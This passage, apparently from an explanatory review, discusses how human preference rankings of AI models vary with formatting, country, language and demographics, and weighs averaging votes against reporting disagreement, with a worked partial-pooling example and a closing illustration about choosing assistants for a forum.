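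Bold text had a much smaller effect when voters had sent more than one message (3.1% higher odds) than when they had sent only one (15.8%). Perhaps people rely less on appearance once they know more about the two models. But users chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or been more careful readers.

An experiment could settle much of this by showing people the same answers with and without bold text. Formatting is misleading people if they vote for formatted answers even when the wrong points are highlighted, but it is helping them if they also find and remember more from those answers. Until then, Zilinskas and colleagues' advice to publish both rankings is sensible. Compar:IA doesn't record who its voters are, so its data can't show whether style matters more to some groups than to others.

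### Preferences in different countries

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) provided the first large set of preferences linked to detailed information about the people who gave them. In late 2023, 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 models and rated the answers on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked for some conversations about personal values and some about controversial subjects, where they expected disagreement.

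The rankings varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, a small Llama model dropped seven places in Asia, a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa, and Google's PaLM 2 dropped four places in the US. But this is weak evidence of cultural differences. Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people were very noisy, and at least 600 of the participants came from the UK or the US, so each of the other regions had few. Rankings also changed with the subject. Zephyr, an open model, did well on controversial topics but not in ordinary conversations, while Anthropic's Claude 2 did the reverse. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region, so regional differences in the rankings could come partly from what people asked about.

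Everyone in PRISM also wrote in English, so participants from non-English-speaking countries were probably not typical of people there. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduced a later dataset, *Community Alignment*, that avoids two of these problems. Two thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 shared questions.

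*Community Alignment* also raises a problem that affects every study in this section. Language models tend to give similar answers by default, and people can't choose an answer they aren't offered. If Americans and Indians wanted different advice about caring for elderly parents, but both answers gave the American version, their votes might look much the same. The dataset therefore uses answers generated to differ from one another. Small differences between countries in other datasets may partly reflect a lack of choice.

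In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) asked native speakers to rate answers to questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Raters from the same culture agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92. This suggests that native speakers share standards for such questions, but it doesn't show that the standards differ between cultures, because the three groups rated different answers. There were also very few raters, only three for the Arabic questions. The answers came from both small and large models, so some were probably much worse than others, which makes agreement easier.

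Where researchers can compare countries more directly, the differences look smaller. In Bhat and colleagues' study, professionals in Australia and the UK tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3. But within each country, about two thirds of the models' scores lay between −0.10 and 0.15, and a model with a lead of 0.25, the full width of that range, wins only 56% of votes. The Compar:IA ranking also matched Arena's French-language ranking (rank correlation 0.78) no better than Arena's overall ranking (0.79). If French speakers had very distinctive tastes, the two French rankings should have matched more closely than that, although the comparisons covered slightly different sets of models.

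### How much a person's group explains

Several studies have found little or no difference between demographic groups. Bhat and colleagues found that neither age nor gender significantly changed how the models ranked. Their study had about 90 votes for each pair of models before the votes were split by age, so it could have missed differences like those in HUMAINE.

Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 550 raters to choose the better course of action, rather than the better AI answer, in more than 2,000 dilemmas, such as whether a manager should admit to being afraid of layoffs. Raters from England, the United States and elsewhere chose the more empathetic action at the same rate, 42% in each group. Men chose it 43% of the time and women 41%. The largest gap between age groups was 6 points, with raters under 35 choosing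 empathy slightly more often.

These averages cover hundreds of dilemmas, so two groups can have the same average even if they make opposite choices on some of them. For example, both groups could average 42% if Americans favoured empathy towards colleagues and the English favoured it towards relatives. The study is therefore good evidence that the groups are about equally inclined towards empathy, but weaker evidence that they would give the same advice in a particular case.

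A better check is whether people in the same group agree with each other more than people in general do. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), 677 people rated how private various texts were, with an overall agreement of 0.39. Agreement within age groups was between 0.36 and 0.41, so people in the same age group agreed about as much as people in general. Geography mattered somewhat more, with agreement of 0.49 among North Americans and 0.45 among Europeans, but only 0.31 among Africans. The study covered privacy rather than AI answers, but it shows how much people can disagree within a group.

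Experience and language may affect ratings more than standard demographics do, though the evidence is limited. In a study of 57 people, *Exploring Human Perceptions of AI Responses*, Candello, Azmat and colleagues (2025) found that native language, experience with AI and familiarity with rating tasks affected how participants rated answers that a model had rewritten to remove harmful content. Only eight participants had no experience with AI and only six had rated texts before, so the findings about AI experience and familiarity with rating depend on very few people.

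Age groups can rank AIs very differently even when age barely predicts how any one person votes. Suppose 55% of younger voters prefer Quill to Wren, while 55% of older voters prefer Wren. With enough votes, the two groups will reliably produce opposite rankings. But guessing a voter's choice from their age would be right only 55% of the time, and age would explain just 1% of the variation in votes. Differences of about this size could produce both HUMAINE's shifts in rank and the low agreement within age groups.

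So demographics can greatly affect a ranking but be nearly useless for choosing an AI model for a particular person. A company that gave every older customer Wren would disappoint 45% of them. It would do better to let customers choose, or to learn from each customer's votes.

### Averaging disagreement or reporting it

An operator who has to choose a single model for everyone can't avoid using some kind of average. Averages also use all the votes, which matters because small samples are unreliable. In simulations with the PRISM data, Kirk and colleagues let random groups of participants pick their favourite model, then checked how well it suited everyone else. Larger groups usually made better choices, and 100 American men chose less well for the population than 100 people from the whole US sample.

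In the same simulations, when 100 white Americans chose the model, the average result for the whole US sample was somewhat better than when a representative 100 chose, but the result for people who weren't white was worse. This may be because white people were the majority and a sample of them identified the majority's favourite more reliably. An operator who looked only at the overall average would have considered the all-white sample an improvement.

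Separate results for every group would reveal such costs, but they are noisy, and an operator who compares enough groups will find some differences by chance. A compromise, which HUMAINE's model uses, is partial pooling. It moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has few votes. In a simple version, the share of a group's difference that remains is

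k = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ (tau) is the typical size of real differences between groups, and s is the standard error of this group's estimate. Suppose τ is 0.3 and Quill scores 0.8 logits higher in a small group's votes than it does overall. If s is 0.6, k is 0.2 and the estimate shrinks to 0.16. With sixteen times as many votes, s would be 0.15, k would be 0.8 and the estimate would be 0.64.

Pooling estimates across groups prevents many false alarms, but it also makes a small minority with unusual preferences look more like the majority than it is. An operator who cares about a particular minority needs to recruit more of its members, because no statistical method can replace the missing votes. Publishing the number of votes and the unpooled estimate for each group also helps.

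People within a group still disagree when votes are reported by group. In Kirk and colleagues' US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when they saw it with three others. A separate ranking for each age group would still have put first a model that many people in that group wouldn't have chosen. Operators should therefore report how the votes split as well as which model won.

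The stakes are higher when one model advises millions of people. Taubenfeld and colleagues asked 25 models about the same dilemmas and found that, where people split evenly, a typical model recommended the same action more than 90% of the time. Answers from ten models agreed at least 83% of the time, so switching to another model would rarely have given people a different view. The study doesn't show that training on averaged preferences caused this, but such training would give developers little reason to preserve both answers.

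If the forum can have only one assistant, Finch is a good choice because it wins most votes against either alternative and neither group ranks it last. If members can pick their own, the operator should also offer Quill and Wren, since most long-standing members prefer Quill to Finch and most new members prefer Wren.
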